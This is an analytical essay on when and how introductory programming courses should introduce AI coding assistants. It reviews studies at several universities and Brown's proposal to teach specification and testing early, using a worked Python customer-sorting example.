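Vadaparty and colleagues compared their students with others by including seven questions from an older international study of introductory courses in the final exam. Their students did about as well as the international average on six questions and about 11% better on the seventh, which asked them to explain in plain English what a piece of code was for. On the temperature exercise, the same scoring would give four points out of four to an answer such as "it counts the days that were warmer than the day before" and two points to a line-by-line description. Students may well get better at describing programs by spending ten weeks describing them to Copilot.

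All seven questions test code reading, and none requires students to write or repair a program. In the Trio experiment, the AI group fell furthest behind in debugging, so the comparison provides little evidence about the skill most at risk. The international average is also a weak benchmark for a selective university, whose students might have beaten it easily in a traditional course. Vadaparty and colleagues acknowledge that their university may do better or worse than that average.

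In two surveys, students described how they felt about working with Copilot. Midway through the term, 15% wrote that it was hindering their learning of the course content and programming fundamentals, and 14% wrote this at the end. In each survey, about a quarter said they relied on it too much. These shares probably understate the concern, because the question was general and students had to raise the issue themselves. The share who called Copilot helpful fell from 69% to 42%, though fewer students answered the second survey. One student who had turned it off after two or three weeks wrote, "I know people who can't code because of co-pilot," and a few wanted the course to introduce Copilot later.

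Vadaparty and colleagues find it odd that students worried about relying on a tool the course was teaching them to use, since nobody would feel over-reliant on a debugger. They suggest that exams without Copilot made it look like a crutch, and that many students did not know how much professionals use such tools (44% thought professionals used them only rarely or sometimes). These reasons may explain part of the worry. But a debugger only helps a student find her own mistake, whereas Copilot can write the whole program, so it seems sensible to worry more about relying on Copilot.

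The projects produced the most encouraging result, but it is hard to interpret. On exams, students with programming experience scored about 3 points higher than those without it, and Black, Latino, Native American and Pacific Islander students scored about 8 points lower than others, after adjusting for the other characteristics the researchers recorded. None of these characteristics predicted project grades. Copilot and the instructors' guidance may have let less prepared students build something good, as the designers hoped. However, nearly everyone scored highly on the projects, so a gap would have been hard to detect. The exam gaps suggest that the less prepared students had not caught up in what they could do alone.

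### Three years of AI in a Python course

The San Diego results cover one term. *Three Years with Classroom AI in Introductory Programming* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed a Python course at Kyushu University in Japan from 2023 to 2025. About 90% of the students called themselves beginners. All of them could use a GPT-based assistant on the course website, which recorded every conversation, and the curriculum barely changed. The comparison group was an earlier 2023 class of 39 students who had no access to the assistant.

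| | Early 2023, no assistant | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 39 | 62 | 126 | 60 |
| Already using AI when the course began | – | 37% | 64% | 92% |
| Requests per student per week | – | 3.05 | 4.68 | 4.75 |
| Share of requests to write code | – | 43% | 8% | 17% |
| Share of requests to check code | – | 8% | 52% | 23% |
| Average assignment score | 96.5 | 96.3 | 98.2 | 98.4 |
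| Average final grade | 4.17 | 4.28 | 4.04 | 4.30 |

Students used the assistant more each year but asked it to write code less often than at the start. In 2024 they mostly asked whether their own code was right, and in 2025 their most common request was for help with an error message (36%). They also went back and forth with it more, such as by asking about an error, changing the code and then asking for a check. The 2023 percentages seem to be based on only 75 requests (32 out of 75 is 42.7%), so they are imprecise, but chance is unlikely to explain a fall from 43% to 8%.

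A less comforting explanation is that students asked other AI tools for finished code. The records cover only the course's own assistant, and by 2025 nearly every student arrived already using AI. However, *Patterns of Learner-AI Interaction and Academic Performance in an Object-Oriented Programming Course* (Lepp, 2026) reports a similar preference among 210 first-year students at the University of Tartu in Estonia, whose course allowed AI for coursework and banned it in assessments. In a survey, they said they used AI significantly more for explanations and debugging than for generating code.

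Results in the Japanese course stayed about the same. Assignment scores could hardly have changed, because students could resubmit until their program passed every test, and the class without the assistant already averaged 96.5. Final grades could have changed more, but a baseline of 39 students is too small to rule out a moderate change. The 95% confidence interval for the change from the baseline to 2025 runs from a fall of about 0.15 grade points to a rise of about 0.4. Ma and colleagues did not compare the classes on a separate test without AI, so the stable grades show that the course kept running normally, but not that students learned as much.

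### Two semesters without AI-written code

Brigham Young University–Idaho delays AI until computer science students have done all the foundational work themselves for two semesters, according to the university's July 2026 newsroom article *Why Computer Science Students Spend Two Semesters Learning to Code*. The department then brings AI into the curriculum and expects students to use it in their projects, where they finish in a few weeks what would otherwise take a semester.

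Nathan Jack, who chairs the department, and his colleagues had asked employers, from Apple, Google and Intel to small start-ups, what they wanted. The employers wanted graduates who could use AI, but they told Jack that it was "a magnifier" that makes good programmers better and the weaknesses of poor ones worse. In class, his department hands out code on paper and students work out with a pencil what it does, because interviewers will ask them to do the same.

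The policy for the department's first course, BYU-Idaho's *CSE 110*, gives the fullest reasons for delaying AI. The department argues that companies need fewer low-skilled developers now that skilled ones can do the same work with AI, so graduates must be skilled to find jobs. Students need a lot of practice writing code before programming becomes natural enough for them to notice when a line is slightly wrong. They also need experience solving problems and finding faults because, according to the department, AI code very rarely works the first time. The last argument is weaker now that coding agents fix many of their own errors.

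The rule bans AI-written code but lets students use AI as a tutor. The department encourages first-course students to ask AI about concepts, errors and finished programs, and gives them a standard prompt that instructs the AI to use examples from a different problem and not to solve the assignment. Students then type all their code themselves, without the AI. Anyone who hands in AI-written code may get a zero or fail the course.

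The department also limits AI in a later course, where BYU-Idaho's *CSE 340* policy encourages students to generate code line by line but not in whole files, and requires them to understand every line they submit. The department considers students ready to have AI write large sections at once only after that. Its rules are not entirely consistent, however. BYU-Idaho's *Generative AI Policy*, an undated department-wide document, encourages students to use AI for coding tasks as long as they disclose it, and makes no exception for beginners. A first-year student who read only that document could reasonably conclude that AI-written code was allowed.

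The university's article contains no exam results, comparison with earlier classes or figures on how many students obey the rule, and the department does not appear to have published such data elsewhere. Its case therefore rests on what employers told it and its own reasoning about practice, although the experiments with the Trio library and at the University of New South Wales offer some support.

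### The case for each order

The strongest practical argument for early use is that some students take only one programming course. A biology student who stops taking programming courses after the first semester at San Diego has learned to build and test a small program with the kind of tool she will probably use later. Under BYU-Idaho's rule, she would stop before the department taught her to work that way. The argument is weaker for a computer science major, who can learn to use AI in her second year and still have years to practice.

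The choice also affects when students start larger projects. With Copilot, beginners can build a game or analyze a data set before they could do either alone, which may keep them interested. BYU-Idaho's students do such projects with AI too, but later. The San Diego course did not test whether early projects persuade more students to continue.

Delaying AI protects students' practice in reading and repairing code, although the San Diego results suggest that reading needs little protection. A course can teach reading with AI-written programs as well as with any others, but students mostly practice repair on their own mistakes, which AI makes rarer. In the trial with schoolchildren, Codex did no measurable harm when all the children had to change each program by hand afterward. A course could therefore allow AI early and require such work, though it would have to design the work carefully and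 make sure students did not delegate it to AI.

Teachers also have trouble enforcing a delay. Kristensen and Høyland's *Introducing Coding Co-pilots in an Introductory Programming Course* describes a first-semester Java course in Norway whose teachers deliberately did not discuss AI until the middle of the 2024 semester. By then, 31% of the students who answered an in-class survey were using it a lot in the course, 44% occasionally and 12% a little. Most wrote that they used it to explain code, debug or get hints. BYU-Idaho would allow these uses, but the teachers had no control over them.

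The Norwegian teachers then gave a two-hour lecture on what AI coding assistants do well and badly, and encouraged students to try one on the next assignment. Only about half did; about 30% could not install one or found it too difficult to use, and the other 20% chose not to. Teachers who plan to introduce AI later therefore cannot assume that students already know how to use it for programming, even when most have used a chatbot.

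The course grade depends entirely on a four-hour exam without AI, and 70% to 75% of that exam is programming. In ten years of results, Kristensen and Høyland found no consistent decline after 2022 and a small improvement in 2024. These results are more relevant to code writing than the San Diego benchmark. However, Norwegian schools made programming compulsory in 2020, so recent students may have arrived better prepared, which could have offset a loss from AI.

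*CS 1.5* (2026) describes a course that combines introductory programming with the mathematics of computer science. Teachers encouraged students to use AI on the final project, but nearly half the class wrote theirs by hand. Both groups did equally well when they had to explain their code to the teachers. Because students chose their own method, this result does not show that the method makes no difference, but it does suggest that a course can hold both groups to the same standard of understanding.

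### Quizzes and interviews after the assignment

A teacher who allows AI on an assignment can check afterward whether students understand what they handed in. *Ensuring Computer Science Learning in the AI Era* calls this "open and verify". In fall 2025, students in a course on evolutionary computation and deep learning at Lawrence Technological University in Michigan could use AI on programming assignments, but had to state what share of the code came from AI. After each deadline they took a closed-book quiz on paper, with tasks such as explaining lines 40 to 50 of a program, filling in missing lines or outlining their own algorithm.

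The instructor also cut most assignments from 5% of the course grade to 2% and made each matching quiz worth 5%. Suppose a student has AI write a perfect program and then scores 40% on the quiz. Under the old scheme she would have earned all 5 points. Under the new one she earns 2 for the program and 2 for the quiz, or 4 points out of 7, so she gains little by handing in code she can't explain.

The correlation between students' stated AI use and their scores stayed weak after the first assignment and quiz. *Ensuring Computer Science Learning in the AI Era* reports nine correlations in all, ranging from −0.16 to 0.20, none statistically significant. The correlation with total course scores was 0.105, but with only 14 students, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.45 to 0.60, so heavy use could have gone with much worse or much better results. In the survey, 93% said the quizzes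 had motivated them to read and understand the code, but they were answering a researcher who was also their instructor.

The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that the quizzes prevented any harm. Its correlations only compare heavier and lighter AI users who all took the same quizzes. The results also may not carry over to beginners, because the instructor designed the approach for upper-level students who had already passed introductory programming courses, and 13 of the 14 participants were graduate students.

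*Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (Fowles, Falor et al., 2026) describes an introductory Python course at Utah State University in fall 2025, in which 96 students could use AI without restriction. Each week, students had a 15-minute interview with a teaching assistant about the program they had submitted. The teaching assistant first kept the code hidden and asked the student to describe the problem and the solution in plain English. The student then explained the code and ran it on test cases. The interview counted for 70% of the assignment mark.

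Students took the same two supervised exams as the classes of 2023 and 2024, which had banned AI. They scored about 2% higher on the first exam than either earlier class. On the second, they scored about the same as the 2023 class and 2% higher than the 2024 class. None of these differences was statistically significant. The exams mainly tested knowledge of Python and code tracing, through multiple-choice and drag-and-drop questions, so they again provide little evidence of whether students could write or repair a program alone.

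Software in the students' code editor recorded their typing. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of characters that came from pasted blocks rose from 61% to 68%, but students spent as long on the assignments and typed as much as before. Fowles and colleagues think the interviews kept them working. The 61% includes students' own code moved from place to place, but it is high for a class that was not allowed to use AI, so some of the 2024 students probably used it anyway. If so, the comparison is partly between AI users who had interviews and AI users who did not, which makes it weaker evidence about the effect of lifting the ban.

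The course had also replaced its lectures with videos and class exercises, partly to free an hour a week for the interviews, and either change could have affected the scores. The interviews also take a lot of staff time. For 96 students they take 24 hours a week, or a little over two hours for each of the 11 assistants. The university has since expanded the interviews to more than 200 students with the same number of assistants, which more than doubles the load. About a third of students who answered a question about what they disliked said that some assistants asked harder questions or marked more harshly than others, and one reported a review that lasted an hour and twenty minutes.

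Still, this is the best evidence so far that a first course can lift its ban on AI without a visible drop in supervised exam scores. The interviews resemble the requirement in Sankaranarayanan's experiment that learners explain AI code before using it, but Utah State's students explained it after they had finished, so they could paste first and study just before the interview. Most students reported spending less than 15 minutes preparing.

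### What a fair comparison would need

Results from these courses cannot show which order is better, because each course changed several things at once. San Diego added Copilot and also changed its aims and projects. A fair comparison would randomly assign students at one university to learn with AI from the first week or to write their own code for two semesters and use AI afterward. Both groups would need the same teaching time and the same checks on their understanding, because otherwise a benefit of weekly interviews could be mistaken for a benefit of early AI.

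Researchers comparing the two approaches would have to wait until both groups had finished the whole sequence, because after one semester the delayed group would have an advantage on tests without AI and the early group on projects with it. At the end, everyone should take tests with and without AI, including one in which they write a program alone and one in which they repair a faulty program that runs without crashing. The comparison should also count everyone who enrolled. If the stricter course drove weaker students away, the average among those who stayed would rise even if nobody had learned more.

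Students who ignored the rule would shrink the measured difference, as rule-breaking could in the Trio pilots, so the trial would need more students. If 40% of the delayed group had AI write their code anyway, and this reduced a true benefit of 0.3 SD to a measured 0.18 SD, the researchers would need about 480 students in each group, instead of about 175, for an 80% chance of detecting it.

Researchers can randomly assign students within an ordinary course. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) reports a trial in a compulsory first programming course at a large North American university. In week 8, the researchers randomly assigned students to one of four versions of a lab on using AI for learning. About six weeks later, the students took a follow-up test on paper, without AI, as part of the supervised final exam. Keeping two groups apart for a year would be much harder, since students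 would share friends and homework across groups, and some would object to their group.

BYU-Idaho could provide weaker evidence much sooner. If it has kept its exams similar, it could publish supervised results from classes before and after it introduced the rule, as Utah State did when it lifted its ban. It could also report how the same students did in later courses where they use AI.

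## The proposal to teach specification and testing from the first course

Fisler, Krishnamurthi and Littman, three computer scientists at Brown University, argue in *Teaching Novice Computing and Programming in the Agentic AI Era* (2026) that the first programming course should become an early course in software engineering now that AI can write the code. Beginners would learn to state exactly what a program must do, test what the AI produces and take responsibility for the result. Professionals who work with AI agents already do much of this, but they learned it after years of writing code.

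### What a compiler guarantees

A compiler is a program that translates code from a programming language into instructions that a computer can run. It guarantees that those instructions always do what the code means under the language's written definition. Compilers have occasional bugs, but most programmers never run into one. A compiler also rejects text that breaks the language's rules, but it does not guarantee that the program does what the programmer wanted. Python code usually runs through an interpreter instead, which provides much the same guarantee, and the faulty temperature program did exactly what its author had written.

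Fisler and colleagues call a coding agent a "flaky compiler". Like a compiler, it turns one language, here English, into a running program. They compare it to the first programming languages of the 1950s, which freed people from writing machine instructions and let many more of them program. But English requests have no precisely defined meaning, and an agent will accept vague instructions, whereas a compiler would stop. The AI model also makes mistakes, and the same request can produce a different program each time.

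Fisler and colleagues add that the agent is, strictly speaking, a synthesizer, a tool that builds some program to fit a description. The user's prompt is then a specification, and the agent can decide anything the user leaves open. They don't consider this problem entirely new, since human programmers also misread requirements and make mistakes, and software engineering developed partly to help people build reliable systems anyway. They conclude that anyone who programs with an agent needs software engineering's methods from close to their first use of one.

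They also warn that AI models tend to do things the usual way, and so make mistakes on unusual tasks. Brown University's *Brown professors devise course to explore generative AI in computer science education* (2026) gives an example from Agentic Studio, a class the three taught in spring 2026 to about 20 students who had already taken at least one computer science course. Students in one of Brown's introductory courses traditionally write the game Tetris, which takes them more than a week and takes AI seconds. When the instructors asked for an upside-down version, in which the pieces rise from the bottom, Anthropic's Claude Code began to make mistakes. One student said the code "kind of worked" but was full of small errors. Newer agents may well manage this game.

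Fisler and colleagues expect trained programmers to differ from others in their ability to "stand behind the products they produce", since anyone can now produce software that comes with a disclaimer. For them, this includes making sure that a program is secure, fast and easy to use. A beginner who could not write a user interface by hand could have AI make one, ask classmates to review it, and then improve it. She would learn that an interface can look impressive and still be hard to use.

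### "Sort the customers by name"

Suppose a shop has a list of customers, each with an ID number and a single name, and someone asks an agent to "sort the customers by name". The request doesn't specify whether capital letters matter, where accented letters go, how to order customers with the same name, or where to put a customer whose name is missing. If the list had separate first names and surnames, the request also wouldn't specify which to sort by.

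A programmer who writes the sort by hand in Python gets a definite answer to all four questions, whether or not she has thought about them:

```python
sorted(customers, key=lambda c: c["name"])
```

Python compares letters by the number that the Unicode standard gives each character. Unaccented capitals come first, then unaccented small letters, then accented letters, so "Zoe" comes before "adam" and "Émile" comes after both. Customers with the same name stay in their original order, and a missing name stops the program with an error. Few shops would want these rules, but they are the same every time. An agent might return this line, a version that ignores capitalization, or one that silently drops customers without a name.

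A tighter specification settles the open questions:

```
Input:  a list of customers. Each has a unique ID number and a name,
        which may be missing.
Output: a new list that contains every customer exactly once.
1. Put names in order from A to Z, ignoring capitals and accents.
2. If two names are the same under rule 1, put the lower ID first.
3. Put customers with no name at the end, lower ID first.
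```

Three tests check the rules:

| Test | Input | Correct output | Faults it catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 Zoe, 2 adam, 3 Émile, 4 Frank | adam, Émile, Frank, Zoe | Capitalized names come first, or É comes after Z |
| 2 | 9 Ana, 4 Ana | 4 Ana, 9 Ana | Customers with the same name stay in their original order |
| 3 | 1 (no name), 2 Zoe | 2 Zoe, 1 (no name) | The program crashes, drops the customer with no name or puts that customer first |

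The one-line Python program fails all three tests. Python marks a missing name with the value `None`, and a carelessly written program can turn that into the word "None" and sort it under N. Test 3 catches this because N comes before Z. If the other customer had been called Ben, the customer with no name would have ended up last by luck, and the faulty program would have passed.

Given the specification, an agent might return this program, which passes every test:

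```python
import unicodedata

def plain(name):
    letters = unicodedata.normalize("NFD", name)
    return "".join(c for c in letters if not unicodedata.combining(c)).casefold()

def sort_customers(customers):
    def position(customer):
        name = (customer["name"] or "").strip()
        return (name == "", plain(name), customer["id"])
    return sorted(customers, key=position)
```

The function `plain` splits "é" into "e" and an accent, drops the accent and removes case differences. `position` makes Python sort by whether the name is missing, then by the plain name, then by ID.

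A first-term student could probably have written the specification and the tests but not this program. However, the program puts "Łukasz" after "Zoe" because Unicode treats the Polish "ł" as a separate letter, with no accent to remove. None of the tests includes an "ł". The specification may also be wrong for some shops. In Swedish, "ö" comes after "z", so a shop in Stockholm would not want rule 1. A Swedish customer would notice the mistake, but no test based on the specification would reveal it.

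### Does a better specification give better code?

*How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (Onagh and Nayebi, 2026) tested the effect of such details with 72 people who had taken courses in requirements engineering, the work of establishing what software must do. Each participant used ChatGPT (GPT-4o) to write one of two small Python programs, one of which suggested free times for a meeting. A third started right away. Another third first filled in a short template covering the goal, inputs, outputs and constraints. The rest first filled in a longer template that also asked for unusual cases, rules for breaking ties, forbidden behavior and conditions that must always hold.

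The researchers ran every program on 33 hidden tests. Compared with writing no specification, the short template reduced failures by only 8.7%, and the longer one reduced them by 47.2%. Answering the sort of question that the customer list raises therefore helped much more than giving the request a tidy structure. Participants without the longer template also overestimated how correct their programs were by about 23 percentage points. Those who used it judged their programs more cautiously, even though the programs were better.

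The experiment then added a requirement. In the meeting program, for example, no meeting could start after 15:00 on a Friday. In the group with the longer template, more people broke something that had worked before, but each broken program lost less of its correct behavior. Even with a good specification, then, programmers still need to rerun the old tests after a change.

The 47.2% may be larger than the benefit in ordinary work. Onagh and Nayebi based their hidden tests partly on plausible rules that the task descriptions did not state, and the longer template prompted people to think about such rules. The participants had also studied how to write requirements, whereas a beginner may not know what to write in a box labeled "edge cases."

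### What to keep and what to cut

Other computer science teachers have reached similar conclusions about the skills that matter. *Reshaping Undergraduate Computer Science Education in the Generative AI Era* (2026) is a white paper from two workshops that the National University of Singapore (NUS) and Google held in Singapore. The first, in November 2025, brought together 30 university teachers and industry practitioners from four continents for three days. Some discussion groups sorted topics under the headings "keep", "cut", "gap" and "threat". The second workshop, a one-day event in January 2026, involved 60 students and recent graduates, about half of them from institutions in Singapore.

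Participants in both workshops wanted to keep mathematics, data structures and algorithms, because people need them to check and debug what AI produces. Students also wanted to keep debugging, operating systems and networking. Participants thought that syntax drills and memorizing libraries mattered less, and according to the white paper, even the choice of programming language is becoming less important. They thought other skills had become more important, including writing specifications, reviewing code critically and finding the unusual cases that AI misses, though the students pointed out that none of these skills is new.

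The white paper describes verification, or checking that a program is right, as a range of methods. For the customer list, the least formal method is to have a colleague read the code, and the three tests are a little stricter. A type checker, which inspects code without running it, could warn that a name may be missing. The strictest method, a mathematical proof, could show that the program meets the specification for every possible list. The white paper suggests that students should learn to use the whole range. However, it concedes that neither workshop clearly distinguished informal checks from proof, so it remains unclear what a graduate who is good at "verification" should be able to do.

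They also present proof as an advantage people have over AI, which is out of date because AI systems now write proofs that a computer can check. Their case for specification is more durable, because somebody has to know that proving the program obeys rule 1 would be no use to the shop in Stockholm.

The workshops did not resolve when students should start to rely on AI. The faculty group wanted to build AI tools into courses from the start so that students could take on larger projects, but it also wanted students to hand low-level coding to AI only after learning the fundamentals. A course could do both by, for example, having students use AI for explanations at first but write the code themselves. The group also proposed teaching specification without much coding by having beginners study a finished program and infer its requirements.

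The white paper reports opinions, and it acknowledges that its participants chose to attend, were probably already interested in AI, and had not tested their proposals. Employers' views came from individual practitioners, not a systematic survey. Google co-organized the workshops and sells AI coding tools, which is a reason to be careful with the advice to use such tools early.

### The ACM survey

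A much larger group of teachers answered a survey for the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computing. *ACM Task Force on Generative AI and Programming Assessment Final Report* (Gordon, Denny and colleagues, 2026) reports 763 responses, collected between May and October 1, 2025. Many people left questions blank, so each percentage applies only to those who answered that question.

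| Question | People who answered | Yes |
|---|---|---|
| Has AI changed the skills needed to create software? | 512 | 69% (32% "definitely", 37% "probably") |
| Have you changed how you teach the course? | 469 | 64% |
| Have you changed how you assess it? | 459 | 68% |

On the first question, 17% said the skills had probably or definitely not changed, and the rest were undecided. The other two questions don't show how many programming courses have changed, because the survey asked teachers to think of the recent course AI had influenced most. A teacher who had changed one course out of four would have answered yes.

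The 412 respondents who named their country came from 49 countries, but 211 worked in the United States. Only ten were from South America and three from Africa. Of the 442 who described their institution, 425 worked at universities or colleges, and just 12 taught in primary, secondary or vocational schools. The survey did not cover students or employers. Gordon and colleagues sent it to several mailing lists, one of which had 14,000 members, so at most about 5% of recipients replied. Teachers who had already reacted to AI may have been more likely to reply.

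The survey offers less support for the Brown proposal than the 69% suggests. Of the 243 people who described how they had changed their teaching, 39 now encouraged AI use or taught students how to prompt it, 31 had redesigned their assignments, and only 17 gave more attention to debugging or testing. None of the themes Gordon and colleagues list is about writing specifications, though 16 people had moved their emphasis from syntax to problem-solving and design. The most common change to assessment was more supervised exams, followed by less weight on take-home work. Most teachers seem to agree that the skills have changed, but many have so far concentrated on finding out what students can do without AI. The counts may be somewhat low because an AI model sorted the answers into themes. The researchers checked the answers it had placed under each theme but don't describe looking for ones it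 had missed.

The survey includes few schoolteachers, but the problem extends beyond universities. In *AI Has Not Made Computer Science Assessment Obsolete*, an opinion piece for the Computer Science Teachers Association, Rane (2026) recalls that the room went quiet when a student was asked why the algorithm in a correct program worked. Rane now lets students use AI while they learn but expects them to explain, adapt and defend what they hand in. This requirement resembles the third part of the Brown proposal, answering for the result, and a teacher can adopt it without redesigning the whole course.

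### Can beginners check what they could not write?

The main objection to the Brown proposal is that people cannot specify or test what they do not understand, and that this understanding may come from writing code. The customer list gives the objection some support. A student who has never seen a missing value turn into the word "None" has little reason to choose Zoe over Ben for the third test, and one who knows nothing about Unicode is unlikely to try "Łukasz".

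But the list also shows the objection's limits. Anyone who has worked in a shop knows that two customers can share a name and that some records are incomplete, and a beginner could learn to ask about such things before writing much code. Specification therefore seems to require knowledge of the people a program serves and the records it handles, as well as knowledge of how programs go wrong. The objection applies mainly to the second kind.

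Knowledge of computing seems to help even people who never look at the code. Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026), in *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, asked 100 university-level students to build small web applications by describing them to an AI, trying the result and asking for changes. The students could not see or edit the code. Those who had scored higher on a computer science test built better applications (r = 0.39), as did better writers (r = 0.29). Taken separately, computer science knowledge accounts for about 15% of the variation in the results and writing for about 8%. Computer science knowledge still predicted success after the researchers allowed for general reasoning ability.

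This supports the claim that people need understanding to direct AI well, but not the claim that they must get it by writing code. Thorgeirsson and colleagues did not assign students to different ways of learning, and students who enjoy computing may both score higher on the test and work harder on the applications. More than four-fifths of the variation was also unrelated to the computer science score. The applications were small and most of their faults were visible on the screen, so knowledge of code might matter more for faults that users cannot see.

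Fisler accepts most of the objection. In fall 2026 she began teaching CSCI 0111E, a pilot course at Brown for people who have never programmed. In Brown University's *Course Design*, she argues that thinking critically about programs depends on a strong mental model of what they can do, and that people form such models by making things, for example by writing code by hand. She concludes that beginners should practice both making things and thinking critically about programs from the start. For each design exercise, students write specifications and review one another's. Then they write the program themselves, have AI write it, or do both and compare the results. They use only chat tools for the first two months and move to agents in the last month.

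The course also checks what students can do alone. According to the syllabus, Brown University bases 55% of the course grade on three tests on paper without devices, and 15% on code reviews in which students explain their decisions to staff. The syllabus warns that students will not learn effectively "without sometimes wrestling with code on your own". But the tests leave out homework-style programming problems, so they may reveal little about whether students have lost skill at writing programs.

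The pilot's supporters may also be too optimistic about time. Brown University's *Welcome to CSCI 0111E!* tells applicants that the course covers the same programming skills as the standard version and adds design and work with agents. But students' time is limited, and Fisler acknowledges that they spend less of it writing code to make room for other activities. If students build their mental model by writing code by hand, doing less of it could weaken the judgment that specification requires. Comparing two programs might build the model just as well, and Fisler hopes to study how such comparisons help.

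Fisler and colleagues admit that they "lack a knowledge-base on how to teach software engineering to novices". Writing code used to be so hard for beginners that teachers often considered even testing too advanced for them, and so had little reason to find out how to teach it. In the ACM survey, nearly half of the 514 teachers who answered a question about barriers said that they lacked examples of good practice. The instructors' own skill with agents can't replace this knowledge. They explain in *Agentic Studio*, Brown University's description of their spring class, that they rely on decades of expertise when they use agents, and so may not notice what a novice is missing. The class was meant to help them find out what novices lack, but its students already had some experience.

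Earlier work with beginners is only modestly encouraging. In *Porpoise*, Krishnamurthi, Thießen and Vahrenhold (2025) describe a tool that lets novices practice writing purpose statements, short descriptions of what a piece of code should do. They tried it at two universities and call their findings "somewhat positive but mixed".

The pilot will not show whether the approach teaches beginners more than ordinary practice does. Brown University left that comparison out of its research questions, partly because it would need a control group and partly because Fisler thinks it is the wrong question now that agents are here to stay. The comparison would still be useful, because a department that uses agents must decide how many weeks of hand-written code should come first. Brown planned to fill the course by lottery, so applicants who missed out and took the standard course could have served as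 a control group. In mid-September the course still had a couple of open seats, so the lottery may have turned few people away. If more students apply next time, Brown could give both groups the same supervised test.
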